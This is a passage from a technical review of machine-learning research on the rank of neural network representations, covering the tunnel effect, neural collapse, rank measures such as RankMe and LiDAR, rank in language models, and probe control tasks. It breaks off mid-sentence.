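In the fully connected network and VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, rank fell across the tunnel layers to about ten, the number of classes. ResNet-34 kept a higher rank, with a spike at layer 29, where its second-to-last stage ends. The spike disappeared when the researchers removed the skip connections.

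The boundary between the two parts depends on the criterion. If ResNet-34's final accuracy on CIFAR-10 were 93%, the two criteria would be about 88% and 91%, and this three-point difference would move the boundary by nine layers. The choice of criterion makes no difference for VGG-19, which has a clear plateau.

Rank falls in VGG-19's tunnel as the representations of images in the same class move closer together and the class centres move apart. Both changes lower a relative rank, because the first reduces the spread along the weaker directions and the second increases it along the strongest ones.

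The later layers matter even where the accuracy curve is flat. Their weights changed little during training, but accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers reset them to their initial values. These layers evidently have to learn to preserve the separation between classes, even if they don't increase it much. But a network doesn't need as many of them. Shorter versions of VGG-19, trained from scratch, did about as well as the original unless they had fewer layers than its extractor. Adding layers to the fully connected network lengthened only the tunnel, which still began at layer 4.

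In VGG-19, the rank of the deeper layers fell close to the number of classes within the first 75 training steps and stayed there.

### New classes and a second task

The probes did worse in the tunnel on classes that the network had not learned. When Masarczyk and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on ten CIFAR-100 classes, accuracy usually peaked at the last layer before the tunnel, then fell along with rank. In ResNet-34, rank and accuracy on the new classes both spiked at layer 29.

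The researchers repeated the test with several other datasets, and accuracy fell least on STL-10. Its photographs come from ImageNet, but nine of its ten classes also occur in CIFAR-10. This suggests that the later layers mainly lose distinctions that the training labels did not require. Training on more classes shortened the tunnel and delayed the drop.

To test what happens when a network learns a second task, the researchers trained VGG-19 on five of the CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, saving its extractor and tunnel after each stage. Exchanging the tunnels made almost no difference. The first extractor scored 92.0% on the first task with its own tunnel and 92.5% with the second tunnel. The second extractor scored about 51% on the first task with either tunnel, so the forgetting had happened in the early layers.

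The researchers then tried to recover the first task by fitting a new linear classifier. It reached 74.4% accuracy when placed directly on the second extractor, but only 56.1% when the activations first passed through the first task's tunnel. These later layers made the old classes harder to recover, even though they had originally learned to classify them.

Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, got different results with ResNet-18 and ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Their network learned 50 classes and then the other 50. When the second task's tunnel replaced the first's, accuracy on the first task fell from 64.0% to 37.6% with images of 32 by 32 pixels, and from 74.4% to 54.3% with images of 224 by 224 pixels. The later layers had therefore learned something specific to each task.

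Their recovery test also favoured keeping the tunnel, with 51.4% for the extractor and tunnel together and 45.6% for the extractor alone on the small images. This test is harder to compare across the two studies because Masarczyk and colleagues retrained only a linear classifier, whereas Harun and colleagues describe fine-tuning the extractor with or without the tunnel, which gives the longer network more layers to adapt. The tunnel-exchange experiments are more closely matched, and their results conflict.

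### Neural collapse and the number of classes

A known pattern called neural collapse may explain why rank falls to about the number of classes. Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described it in 2020 for the last hidden layer of classifiers that had trained until they made no errors on their training data. It has four parts:

1. The activations of all images in a class converge to a single point, the class mean.
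2. Measured from their common centre, the class means have equal lengths and are as far apart in angle as possible. Three classes form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron.
3. The weights for each class in the final classifier point in the same direction as the class mean.
4. The network predicts the class whose mean is nearest.

The first two parts determine the rank. With C classes of equal size, the class means of the centred data add up to zero, so the last mean can be computed from the others and the rank is at most C − 1. Because the means are equally spaced, the rank is exactly C − 1. Complete neural collapse therefore gives a rank of 9 for CIFAR-10 and 99 for CIFAR-100.

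The tunnel resembles neural collapse, but it begins many layers earlier, and its low rank appears long before training accuracy reaches 100%. Its activations also do not have to meet all four conditions of neural collapse.

A rank of C − 1 in the logits is weaker evidence of neural collapse than the same rank in a hidden layer. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so varying the logits in that direction doesn't reduce the cross-entropy loss. With ten classes, the logits have only nine directions that affect the loss, whether or not each class has collapsed to a point.

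### Rank-deficit bias

Some networks end up with a rank well below C − 1, which Masarczyk and colleagues call rank-deficit bias in *Unpacking Softmax*. They produced it by raising the softmax temperature, a constant that divides the logits, so that training started with small logits.

The table shows the rank of the logits after training, computed with PyTorch's default cutoff. The transfer loss is the relative drop in probe accuracy on out-of-distribution data from the best layer to the last. In each pair, the first number is for normal training and the second is for small initial logits.

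| Network | Training data | Logit rank | Transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 99 → 59 | 19% → 50% |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 99 → 72 | 16% → 51% |
| ResNet-34 | ImageNet-100 | 99 → 42 | 6% → 52% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-100 | 99 → 27 | 5% → 50% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k | 947 → 128 | 5% → 22% |

Small initial logits also made probe accuracy level off earlier. In ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1k, the full set of 1,000 classes, probes normally reached 99% of the final accuracy only at the last layer, but with small initial logits they reached it 78% of the way through the network.

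Masarczyk and colleagues propose the following mechanism:

1. Small logits give every class nearly the same probability. With 100 classes, the loss for every image starts near log 100, or about 4.6.
2. The temperature is fixed, so the network can lower its loss only by making the logits larger.
3. The logits are the product of the last layer's weights and its incoming activations. This product grows quickly if the weights stretch most in the direction where the activations already vary most. Training brings the two into line, and does so in several layers at once.
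4. The stretching multiplies from layer to layer. If each of eight layers doubles the aligned direction and stretches another by a factor of 1.5, the first grows 256-fold and the second about 26-fold. Two directions that started equal now differ by a factor of ten.
5. At first, only one direction aligns strongly. In a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10, two more began to grow around the eighth pass through the data. The others fell below the relative cutoff, so the numerical rank dropped.
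6. The gradients depend on the activations and lose rank with them, which makes it hard for the network to develop new directions later.

The network can still classify well because, as noted earlier, the softmax can raise the rank again.

The best evidence that logit size drives rank comes from experiments on a single eight-layer network, in which researchers varied the size of the initial weights. Smaller weights gave smaller logits and a lower rank after training. When the researchers adjusted the temperature so that the logits started at the same size, the final ranks were nearly identical. Adding layer normalisation, which rescales each activation vector, prevented the rank from collapsing even when the logits were small.

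The same account may explain the clear tunnel in VGG-19, whose initial logits are orders of magnitude smaller than those of the ResNets. Lowering the temperature to match ResNet-18's logits moved the collapse to deeper layers, but the two networks still learned different solutions, so architecture must also matter in ways other than its effect on initial logit size.

### Which networks have a tunnel

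The first tunnel experiments used only small images and at most 100 classes. To find out how far the effect extends, Harun and colleagues trained 64 networks, including vision transformers, and fitted 8,604 probes. For each network and each of eight out-of-distribution datasets, they divided the probe accuracy at the last hidden layer by the accuracy at the best layer. A network that retained less than 80% of its best layer's accuracy on average counted as having a strong tunnel, and one that retained at least 95% counted as having a negligible one. Of the 64 networks, 39 had strong tunnels, 13 medium, 8 weak and 4 negligible.

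This measure is based on new classes because using accuracy on the training classes can put the boundary in the wrong place. In one 17-layer VGG network, accuracy on the training classes reached 95% of its final value at layer 14, but accuracy on new classes had been falling since layer 9.

The number of training classes had the largest effect on how much of their best accuracy the networks kept. On average, networks trained on CIFAR-10 kept 36%, compared with 73% for CIFAR-100. Increasing the number of classes also weakened the tunnel when the total number of images stayed at 10,000, while adding images per class made less difference. Randomly cropping and flipping the training images raised the average from 64% to 78%. Increasing a VGG network from 11 to 17 layers lowered it from 89% to 69%.

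Masarczyk and colleagues linked longer tunnels to networks with far more parameters than their task needs. When Harun and colleagues analyzed eight variables together, the ratio of parameters to training images played only a minor role.

Larger images usually weakened the tunnel, and the drop in rank was smaller too. In the 17-layer VGG network trained on ImageNet-100, rank fell sharply in the later layers with 32 by 32 images but stayed much higher with 224 by 224 images.

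A small vision transformer trained without cropping or flipping showed the opposite pattern, retaining 95% with small images and 64% with large ones. Its last layer averaged about 32% accuracy in both cases, but its best layers averaged about 34% with small images and 47% with large ones, as calculated from the reported percentages. A tunnel can therefore be strong because the middle layers are unusually good, or weak because no layer is.

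Widely used networks trained on all of ImageNet had little or no tunnel, with one exception. Three vision transformers trained by self-supervised methods, which learn from images without labels, retained 98 to 99.7%, and a supervised one retained 96%. Two ConvNeXt networks, a newer convolutional design, retained 95 to 96%. ResNet-50 retained 82% with supervised training and 86% with self-supervised training. Because these networks differ in architecture, augmentation and training time, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one of these factors. Harun and colleagues also describe the self-supervised networks as fine-tuned on ImageNet, so the results don't show the effect of training without labels alone.

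Other studies with more classes found similar results. In *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), probe accuracy on 300 classes peaked only at the end of ResNet-152. Probe accuracy also kept improving up to the last layers in Alain and Bengio's work on ImageNet networks.

*Conditional Predictive Sufficient Statistics for Visual Representation Learning* (2026) reports a small experiment on a self-supervised image model that learns by prediction, with probes after each block. Removing one part of the training method cut the first layer's effective rank on MNIST from 17.1 to 4.0 and the best probe accuracy from 87.3% to 60.0%. On CIFAR-10, rank fell from 21.0 to 2.1, but accuracy stayed at about 33%. This is weak evidence that rank doesn't matter, because the model had learned little that a loss of rank could destroy. A linear classifier on the raw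 pixels already scored 32.1%.

### Whether falling rank causes the loss of transfer

A probe can separate new classes even when a layer's rank is low, as long as the remaining directions distinguish those classes. For example, ten classes placed at different points around a circle occupy only two dimensions, yet a linear classifier can separate them all by giving each class a score that is highest in its own direction.

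Rank and transfer could also fall together because of a common cause. Training on class labels makes the activations for images of the same class more alike. This lowers rank and erases differences within the class that a new task may need, such as those between models of truck. If all images in a class had identical activations, no classifier could use those activations to tell two trucks apart.

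The temperature experiments in *Unpacking Softmax* show that the rank of the logits, at least, cannot explain the loss. Masarczyk and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 at four temperatures and fitted probes to SVHN, a dataset of house number photos.

| Temperature | Logit rank | Transfer loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 10% |
| 10 | 99 | 30% |
| 100 | 94 | 48% |
| 200 | 57 | 43% |

Most of the loss appeared before the rank fell much, and the largest fall in rank came with a slightly smaller loss. On CIFAR-10, the logit rank of the same architecture stayed at 9 while the loss rose from 8% to 52%. In VGG-19 on CIFAR-100, rank fell from 74 to 45 between temperatures of 1 and 100, but the loss was 69% at both. The hidden layers may still have lost rank in all of these networks, but logit rank cannot show this because the number of classes limits it.

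Raising rank directly is a better test. In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) added a term to the training loss that pushes each image's activation vector away from its nearest neighbour. They trained VGG networks on ten ImageNet classes with different strengths of this term. The effective rank of the last hidden layer was 2,212 without the term and 4,815 at its strongest setting. Between the same two settings, average probe error on eight other datasets fell from 77.8% to 65.0%, while error on the original ten classes rose from 9.2% to 12.8%.

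This result shows that spreading out the activations can improve transfer, but it doesn't show that rank is the reason. The added term also preserves differences between images of the same class, which could help by itself. Between the two strongest settings, rank rose by more than 1,000, but error fell by only 0.2 points. The rank figures also call for caution, because a plot in the same paper shows an effective rank near 10 for a VGG network trained on ten ImageNet classes without the added term.

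Neural collapse doesn't fully explain transfer either. Harun and colleagues measured collapse by comparing the spread within classes with the spread between class means, where a lower score means stronger collapse. Networks trained with cross-entropy and with squared error had similar scores, 2.18 and 2.27, but their probe errors on new datasets were 41.9% and 59.6%. For a small vision transformer, the full method for reducing collapse raised the score from 2.47 to 5.77 but barely changed probe error, from 52.7% to 52.6%.

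The probes may also overestimate how much information the tunnel loses. In the original tunnel experiments, Masarczyk and colleagues trained the probes for a fixed 30 passes through the data. Gradient-based training can take a long time to find the large weights needed to read directions with little variance. If the tunnel shrinks the directions that separate the new classes without erasing them, a probe may miss information that is still there.

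Two experiments could help separate these explanations. One would reduce the activations from the best early layer to the numerical rank of the tunnel's last layer, keeping only their strongest directions, and fit a new probe. If accuracy fell as far as it does in the tunnel, losing the weaker directions would be enough to explain the poor transfer. The other would rescale the last layer's directions to equal variance before fitting the probe. If accuracy recovered, that would mean the tunnel had weakened the information about the new classes without destroying it.

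## Whether rank predicts probe accuracy and task performance

In the tunnel experiments, rank and accuracy on new classes often fell together. If rank predicted accuracy in general, researchers could skip the probe. Studies have found this link in some comparisons but not in others.

### Four cases where rank and accuracy come apart

The earlier example of ten classes around a circle extends to any number of classes. If the classes are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 and all the examples of a class are at the same point, a linear probe can score each class by the cosine of the angle between its point and the example's. The two singular values are equal, so all the rank measures described earlier equal 2.

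This arrangement leaves little room for variation within a class. The nearest wrong class scores 0.81 with ten classes but 0.99998 with 1,000, where neighbouring points are only 0.006 apart. In 999 dimensions, 1,000 points at the same distance from the centre can all be 1.41 from one another. More directions therefore make it easier to keep noisy classes apart, even though classes can be separable without them.

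Pure noise gives the opposite result. The features have full rank, but a probe trained on them does no better than guessing on new inputs. With 512 random features and 10,000 inputs, the numerical rank is 512 at any tolerance below about 0.6.

Rank can also change while the best probe's predictions stay the same. Multiply every activation vector h by an invertible matrix M, and multiply each of the probe's weight vectors w by the inverse of Mᵀ. The scores do not change, because

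(M⁻ᵀw) · (Mh) = w · h.

Suppose a layer has 512 independent features with equal variance. Multiplying one of them by 10,000 lowers the numerical rank at a tolerance of 0.001 from 512 to 1, but an unpenalised probe can make the same predictions by dividing one weight by 10,000. Dividing the other 511 features by 10,000 instead gives the same relative spectrum, and therefore the same rank, but a penalised probe would now have trouble reading those features.

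In the last case, the classes differ only along a direction with little variance, like the short axis of the long thin cloud. Suppose that 100 directions have a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated to the label, and one more has the value 0.01 for one class and −0.01 for the other. Deleting that last direction lowers an unpenalised probe's accuracy from 100% to 50%, but the numerical rank at a tolerance of 0.0316 stays at 100, and the entropy rank falls by less than 0.1.

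### RankMe and image networks trained without labels

The best-known evidence that rank predicts probe accuracy in trained networks comes from Garrido and colleagues, who studied joint-embedding methods. These methods train a network to produce similar outputs for two altered versions of a photograph, such as different crops. A network could do this by giving every photograph the same output, so each method includes some way of keeping different photographs apart. When this only partly works, the outputs vary in just a few directions, a problem researchers call dimensional collapse.

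Garrido and colleagues trained 110 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with five methods: SimCLR, VICReg, slight modifications of these two, and DINO. Within each method, they varied settings such as the learning rate, the weight decay and the balance between terms in the training loss. They computed entropy rank from the projector's outputs. Their main probes used the encoder's outputs on ImageNet and ten other datasets; the encoder is the part that people keep after training. They therefore measured rank and probe accuracy on different activation matrices.

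Among networks trained with the same method, those with a higher rank generally had higher probe accuracy. The trend was clearest for DINO. On satellite photographs, all the networks scored about the same, whatever their rank. On photographs of cars, the VICReg network with the highest rank was not the most accurate, and a few networks with full rank had low accuracy. The overall pattern was similar with a three-layer classifier or a nearest-neighbour classifier in place of the linear probe.

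They also used rank to choose training settings, picking the value that gave the highest rank. Compared with choosing by labelled ImageNet validation accuracy, this lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than half a point on average. Across nine choices, with probes on the projector's outputs, the largest loss was 1.3 points. A rival method, which chooses by how quickly the covariance eigenvalues fall, lost 23.5 points in one case. For SimCLR's temperature, choosing by rank lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.4 points but raised accuracy on the other datasets by 1.7 points on average.

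Choosing networks by rank gave less consistent results after fine-tuning with few labels. With 1% of ImageNet's labels, the SimCLR network chosen by rank reached 30.9% accuracy, compared with 34.6% for the best one available. With 10% of the labels, the gap was 0.8 percentage points.

### What the argument for RankMe proves

Garrido and colleagues support their results with two pieces of mathematics. One concerns regression, in which a probe predicts a table of numbers Y. No table of rank R can match Y with a squared error below

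σ²_{R+1}(Y) + σ²_{R+2}(Y) + …,

where the terms are the squares of Y's remaining singular values. A linear probe's output has at most the rank of the activations, plus one for the constant. Activations of low rank therefore put a floor under the error.

That floor does not limit classification in the same way. If ten classes are equally common and each label is a row with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, the table of labels has ten equal singular values. A probe on ten classes spaced evenly around a circle has an output of rank 3, so it leaves at least 70% of the table's squared size unexplained, and the best linear fit reaches that minimum. That fit still labels every example correctly, because it gives the correct class a score of 0.30 and the nearest wrong classes 0.26.

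The other part of the argument is Cover's theorem, by which a random labelling is more likely to be linearly separable when the points span more dimensions. The theorem cannot explain why one network scores several percentage points higher than another on ImageNet, because the training set is too large for the number of features. A linear probe on the encoder's 2,048 features can separate half of all random two-class labellings of about 4,100 points. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs, and for that many points the share is practically zero at any rank up to 2,048.

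Both results also concern exact rank, whereas RankMe is an entropy rank, which can rise or fall while the exact rank stays the same. The mathematics gives a reason to expect rank and performance to be related, but the evidence is experimental. Garrido and colleagues had to check test accuracy, and also that better probe results on the projector went with better results on the encoder. They also found that ranks on ImageNet were almost perfectly proportional to ranks on other datasets, with correlations above 0.99, though the pattern was less clear for the car photographs.

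The RankMe paper says that high rank is necessary but not sufficient for good performance, and that researchers should compare rank only between runs of the same method, because factors other than collapse also affect performance. "Necessary" can only describe the networks trained for the paper, since the circle example shows that linear classifiers in general don't require high rank. A reasonable reading is that rank detects collapse, a common way for these methods to fail, but is less useful for distinguishing between networks that have avoided it.

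### LiDAR and directions that distinguish images

Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023) object in *LiDAR* that training can raise rank without making the outputs more useful. For example, VICReg's loss includes terms that directly reward features that vary and are uncorrelated with each other, and random outputs would satisfy those terms. A high rank may therefore show only that training satisfied them.

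Their alternative counts the directions that distinguish one photograph from another. To compute it, a researcher takes a set of photographs, makes several altered copies of each, and runs all the copies through the network. For three of the five training methods, 1,000 photographs with 50 copies each were enough. The calculation then uses two covariance matrices:

- Σb describes how the average output for each photograph varies between photographs.
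- Σw describes how the copies of a photograph vary around their own average, with a small constant added to each variance.

LiDAR is the entropy rank of the eigenvalues of

Σw^(−1/2) Σb Σw^(−1/2).

Each eigenvalue is the ratio of the variance between photographs to the variance between copies along one direction. Suppose one direction has a variance of 4 between photographs and 1 between copies, and another has variances of 0 and 4, respectively. The total variances are 5 and 4, so the ordinary entropy rank is close to 2. The LiDAR eigenvalues are 4 and 0, which gives a score of 1, because the second direction doesn't help tell photographs apart.

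This definition removes one of the four problems above, because an invertible rescaling changes both covariance matrices in the same way and so leaves the LiDAR score unchanged, apart from the effect of the small constant. The score also excludes noise that differs between copies of the same photograph. But a direction that distinguishes photographs may still be irrelevant to a given label. If the task is to recognise dog breeds, for example, a direction that records the background colour adds to the score without making the probe more accurate.

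Thilak and colleagues calculated the Kendall correlation between each of the two measures and probe accuracy on ImageNet. They also computed entropy rank on altered copies of the photographs instead of the clean originals. The networks included I-JEPA and data2vec, which learn by predicting the features of hidden parts of an image.

| Training method | Entropy rank | Entropy rank, altered copies | LiDAR |
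|---|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA, one setting varied at a time | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| I-JEPA, settings chosen at random | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| data2vec | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| SimCLR | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| VICReg | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.81 |

A correlation of 0.21 means that rank ordered about 60% of pairs of VICReg networks correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. LiDAR ordered about 90% correctly. But the VICReg result doesn't directly contradict Garrido and colleagues, because Thilak and colleagues computed both measures from the encoder's outputs. When they used the projector's outputs, LiDAR did much worse, and its correlation with accuracy was sometimes negative.

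Choosing the network with the highest rank can give poor accuracy even when rank correlates strongly with accuracy, because a single inaccurate network can have the highest rank. In the random search over I-JEPA's settings, entropy rank had a correlation of 0.83 with accuracy, yet the network with the highest rank scored 53.4%, while the best scored 69.0%. Using altered copies raised the correlation to 0.90 but led to the same choice. Selecting by the version of LiDAR in the table gave a network with 61.2% accuracy, and selecting by another version, computed from I-JEPA's second encoder, gave one with 66.9%.

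Rank was also a poor guide to when training should stop. In some I-JEPA runs, rank rose early and then quickly fell, while probe accuracy peaked much later. In the runs that varied how much of the image the network had to predict, rank followed accuracy well only for the worst network, which fits the idea that rank mainly detects failure.

### A correlation that vanished in reinforcement learning

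Evidence from reinforcement learning shows that the result can depend heavily on which networks a study includes. *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* reported that srank often collapsed in programs that learned Atari games from recorded play, and that scores often fell at the same time. Gulcehre and colleagues tested whether the collapse caused the poor scores, using the srank of the last hidden layer on Atari, a set of small diagnostic tasks, and a three-dimensional game environment.

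They first looked at Atari runs with one learning algorithm, small batches of 32 examples and a few learning rates. In these runs, programs with a higher srank tended to score higher. When they added other models and a much wider range of settings, the relationship disappeared, and they write that it "almost reverses".

The broad set included runs with 12 learning rates spanning a thousandfold range, and runs with 128 combinations of other choices, such as the activation function, the amount of data and extra terms in the loss. Several of these choices raised srank without necessarily improving the score. If longer training lowers both rank and score, the two will be correlated among runs that differ only in training length. That correlation can be hidden by adding runs with a different activation function that have much higher rank but similar scores.

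The meaning of a low srank also changed during training. At first, the programs learned simple behaviours that ignored much of what happened in the game, and srank fell very low. They then learned more complex behaviours and scored higher. Some later could no longer fit even their training data. A low srank could therefore come from a program that had only begun to learn or from one that had deteriorated.

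Gulcehre and colleagues found a strong correlation between rank and task performance in one setting, when networks with ReLU activations trained for a long time on a fixed dataset. Such networks can accumulate dead units, which lower rank and leave the network less able to learn. This explanation would not apply to a network whose rank is low for another reason.

The study measured game score, which depends on the whole learning process and not only on what a linear probe could read from a layer. It still gives reason for caution about RankMe. RankMe's rule against comparing different methods may not be strict enough, because the activation function and dataset size can change rank even when the learning algorithm stays the same.

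### Rank during language-model training

With language models, researchers can compare stages of one model's training, its layers, or separately trained models. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) compared training stages, using saved versions of OLMo-2 and Pythia, two families of openly released models. For each version, they took the last layer's activations at the final token of each of 15,000 texts and computed the entropy rank of the covariance eigenvalues.

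Training loss fell almost steadily, but rank dropped quickly while the learning rate was rising at the start, grew two- to threefold, and then fell again. This pattern appeared in models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, although OLMo-2 7B showed signs of further rises and falls late in training.

Different abilities improved at different stages. While rank was growing, Pythia's predictions became more like those of a program that looks up the longest matching phrase in the training data, and this similarity peaked near the end of the growth stage. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved while rank was growing and while it was falling. But most of the improvement on TriviaQA, which asks for facts without giving options, came while rank was falling. A model can therefore have the same rank at two points in training, once while rank is growing and once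 while it is falling, but very different accuracy on TriviaQA.

Li and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall in rank in a small linear model trained with cross-entropy. The pattern appeared only when some classes were much more common than others and there were fewer features than classes, and both conditions hold in language models. The model first separated the common classes, which spread its activations over more directions. It then separated the rare classes by reusing those directions, and its activations grew most along the strongest ones, so the entropy rank fell while the model was still learning new distinctions. If either condition was missing, rank rose and then levelled off without falling.

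During later training of a model based on Llama 3.1, rank rose while the model learned to imitate example answers and then to produce answers that people preferred. Rank fell during the last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The resulting lower-rank model solved more competition mathematics problems than the earlier version when both had 16 attempts at each problem, but fewer when both had 256.

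Li and colleagues also found evidence that weaker directions matter. When they kept only the ten strongest directions of Pythia-1B's activations, accuracy on SciQ fell from 83.8% to 22.5%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Removing the strongest directions had little effect. This is consistent with the faint label example, where a direction's variance is a poor guide to its importance. But part of the drop could have occurred because the output layer received activations unlike those it was trained on.

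### Rank across the layers of a language model

Skean and colleagues compared layers within a model by testing each layer's activations on 32 tasks, including classifying texts and grouping similar ones. Some middle layer beat the last layer on nearly every task, and the average gain ranged from 2 to 16 percentage points depending on the model.

They measured spread with matrix-based entropy. The exponential of the version they mostly used is an entropy rank computed from σ² instead of σ. In their main comparison of architectures, the rows of A were the tokens of a single text.

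In Pythia, which predicts each token from the ones before it, this entropy dipped in the middle layers, close to where task performance was best. BERT, which reads a whole text at once, had high entropy in every layer. An image model that predicts patches in order had the same dip as Pythia and also did best in its middle layers. In four other image transformers, accuracy rose through the last layer. Among layers of models that predict the next item, lower entropy can therefore coincide with better features, the opposite of what Garrido and colleagues found among separately trained networks.

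However, the tasks used one vector per text, while the entropy described the tokens within a text. A layer could bring the tokens of each text together while keeping different texts well apart.

Skean and colleagues also reported that all their measures were strongly related to task performance across Pythia's layers. They used distance correlation, which runs from 0 for independent quantities to 1 for strongly dependent ones. It detects curved relationships as well as straight ones but has no sign, so someone choosing a layer cannot tell from it whether higher entropy is better or worse.

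### Rank across 108 language models

Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) ran the largest controlled comparison between language models, in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*. They trained 108 models with the OLMo design, in six sizes from 4 to 75 million parameters, excluding embeddings. Their main measure was the entropy rank of the unembedding matrix, divided by the largest value that rank could take. This matrix holds the weights that turn the last layer's activations into a score for each token, so its rank describes the model's weights rather than its activations. They also measured the last layer's activations at the final token of each text.

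Models whose unembedding matrix had a higher rank usually had a lower loss, but there were many exceptions. Among the models with 28 million parameters and a loss near 5, rank varied from 40% to 80% of its maximum. The table gives the Spearman correlation between rank and loss, which compares the order of the models by rank with their order by loss. A negative value means that models with a higher rank tended to have a lower (better) loss.

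| Matrix | No adjustment | Adjusted for model size and amount of training text | Adjusted for all training settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unembedding weights | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.13 |
| Last-layer activations | 0.77 | −0.01 | −0.12 |

Without adjustment, the correlations for the two matrices have opposite signs. Differences in model size and the amount of training text accounted for most of both correlations. After adjustment for all the training settings, neither was statistically significant. Another table in the same paper gives −0.26 instead of −0.13 for the unembedding matrix, which is still a weak correlation. Adding rank to a prediction based on model size, training text and computing effort did not make the prediction more accurate.

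Several training settings changed rank and loss in different ways:

- Larger batches raised the rank, but the loss was lowest at an intermediate batch size.
- Stronger weight decay raised the rank, yet the two smallest sizes did best with weak decay.
- Keeping the learning rate higher at the end of training raised both the rank and the loss.
- Training on more text raised the rank and lowered the loss, although these runs also used larger batches.

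The last of these changes could produce a correlation across the whole collection even if rank had no effect on the loss.

However, if larger batches improved a model by raising its rank, adjusting for the settings by comparing only models with the same batch size would hide that benefit. Higher rank alone is unlikely to explain the improvement, since weight decay and the learning rate both raised rank in models that got worse. Testing the effect of rank itself would require changing it while keeping the other settings fixed, as Kulkarni and colleagues recommend.

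Kulkarni and colleagues also examined an earlier claim that low rank makes small language models deteriorate late in training. The smallest Pythia models get worse near the end, and in Pythia-14M the rank of the unembedding matrix drops sharply at the same time. They trained an OLMo-style model with almost the same design and found neither the deterioration nor the drop in rank. A version trained with less text and smaller batches did reach a low rank, but its loss kept improving, so low rank is not enough to cause the deterioration.

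Low rank did coincide with one practical weakness. Some of the smallest models had a very low rank and became much worse after quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, even though their loss before quantization was good.

The evidence against rank is also weaker for larger models. With all the settings taken into account, the correlation was 0.02 for models with 4 million parameters and −0.48 for models with 75 million, and only the second was statistically significant. Rank could be more informative at larger scales, but this study is not enough to establish that, because it had only 18 models of each size and even the largest were tiny by current standards.

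### Similar accuracy at different ranks

Repeating the same training with different random seeds avoids the problem of changed settings. Larson (2026), in *The Gradient Does Not See Rank*, did this with a version of GPT-2 that reasons in activations instead of words. Before it answers, the model takes six internal steps, each passing through a 16 by 16 matrix called Z. Rank here is measured on one matrix for one question, not on a table of many inputs. If each direction of Z held a separate line of reasoning, the rank of Z would show how many lines the model was following at once.

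Larson trained the model three times on ProsQA, a set of artificial logic puzzles with one correct answer and one distractor. In one run, the entropy rank of Z ended near 4 and the model's best accuracy was 81.3%. In the other two, the ranks ended at about 12 and 13, with accuracies of 78.9% and 82.8%. The threefold difference in rank made no clear difference to accuracy, but the test had only 128 puzzles, so each score has a margin of error of about 7 points.

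Reducing Z to its single strongest direction also had almost no effect, changing accuracy by at most 0.6 points in four versions of the experiment. But accuracy also barely changed when Larson applied a similar reduction at six comparable positions in an ordinary GPT-2 model without the matrix. Putting random numbers in those positions made no difference either. The test therefore can't distinguish a model that doesn't depend on the rank of Z from one that doesn't use Z at all.

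The three different ranks fit both explanations equally well, although Larson argues that they support the first. If the answer doesn't depend on Z, training doesn't favor one rank over another, so the ranks can differ. This is a real possibility, because in earlier work that Larson cites, a related model scored 96.6% on ProsQA without its internal steps and 99.0% with them.

Linear probes on Z also recovered little information about the answer. They scored 0.673 at predicting the correct category, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes on an ordinary GPT-2 model that had never been trained on ProsQA scored 0.846 with half as many features. When the probes had to distinguish the correct answer from the distractor, those on Z did little better than chance. The experiment shows that training left the rank of Z largely unconstrained, but it is weaker evidence about a matrix on which the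 model's answers depend.

### Directions that reach the output

A layer's activations can also vary in many directions that have little effect on the model's output. *Capacity without Access* (ICML 2026) examines the covariance of a language model's activations at each depth. In the middle layers, variance was spread over many directions, but the activations had only a small component in the directions relevant to the output.

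The study uses "capacity" for the breadth of a layer's spectrum and "accessibility" for its overlap with the output's directions. To separate the two, it adds a path that carries activations from middle layers straight to the output. The resulting changes in behaviour suggest that the middle layers had learned useful features, but their geometry limited how far the output could use them. Rank measures only capacity, so two layers with the same rank can contribute very different amounts to a prediction.

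*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) shows why ranking directions by how much a change along them moves the logits can mislead about which ones matter to the output. The choice of the next token depends mainly on the differences between the logits of a few plausible tokens, and those differences can be small, so a direction that barely moves the logits overall can still change which token comes first.

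## Whether probe accuracy reflects the network or the probe

We can't tell from a probe's accuracy alone why it succeeds. Suppose a probe on a language model's activations labels parts of speech with 97% accuracy. The network may have organised its activations by part of speech. But the probe could also have learned each word's part of speech itself, from activations that only identify the word, or it could be relying on something that tends to accompany the right answer, such as the -s at the end of a plural.

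Studies of this kind were especially common between 2016 and 2019, when researchers built up a catalogue of the information present in activations (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). The main controls date from the end of that period.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compared them to craftspeople, because a probe's accuracy depends on its own ability to learn a task as well as on the representation it is given. They measured that ability by training probes on a task unrelated to grammar.

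This control task gives each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, with the same frequencies as the real tags. Every occurrence of the word then has that tag, whatever the sentence. If "dog" happens to get the adverb tag, it counts as an adverb everywhere. A probe can learn this only by recognising each word and memorising its tag, and it has to guess for words that were not in its training data. The measure is

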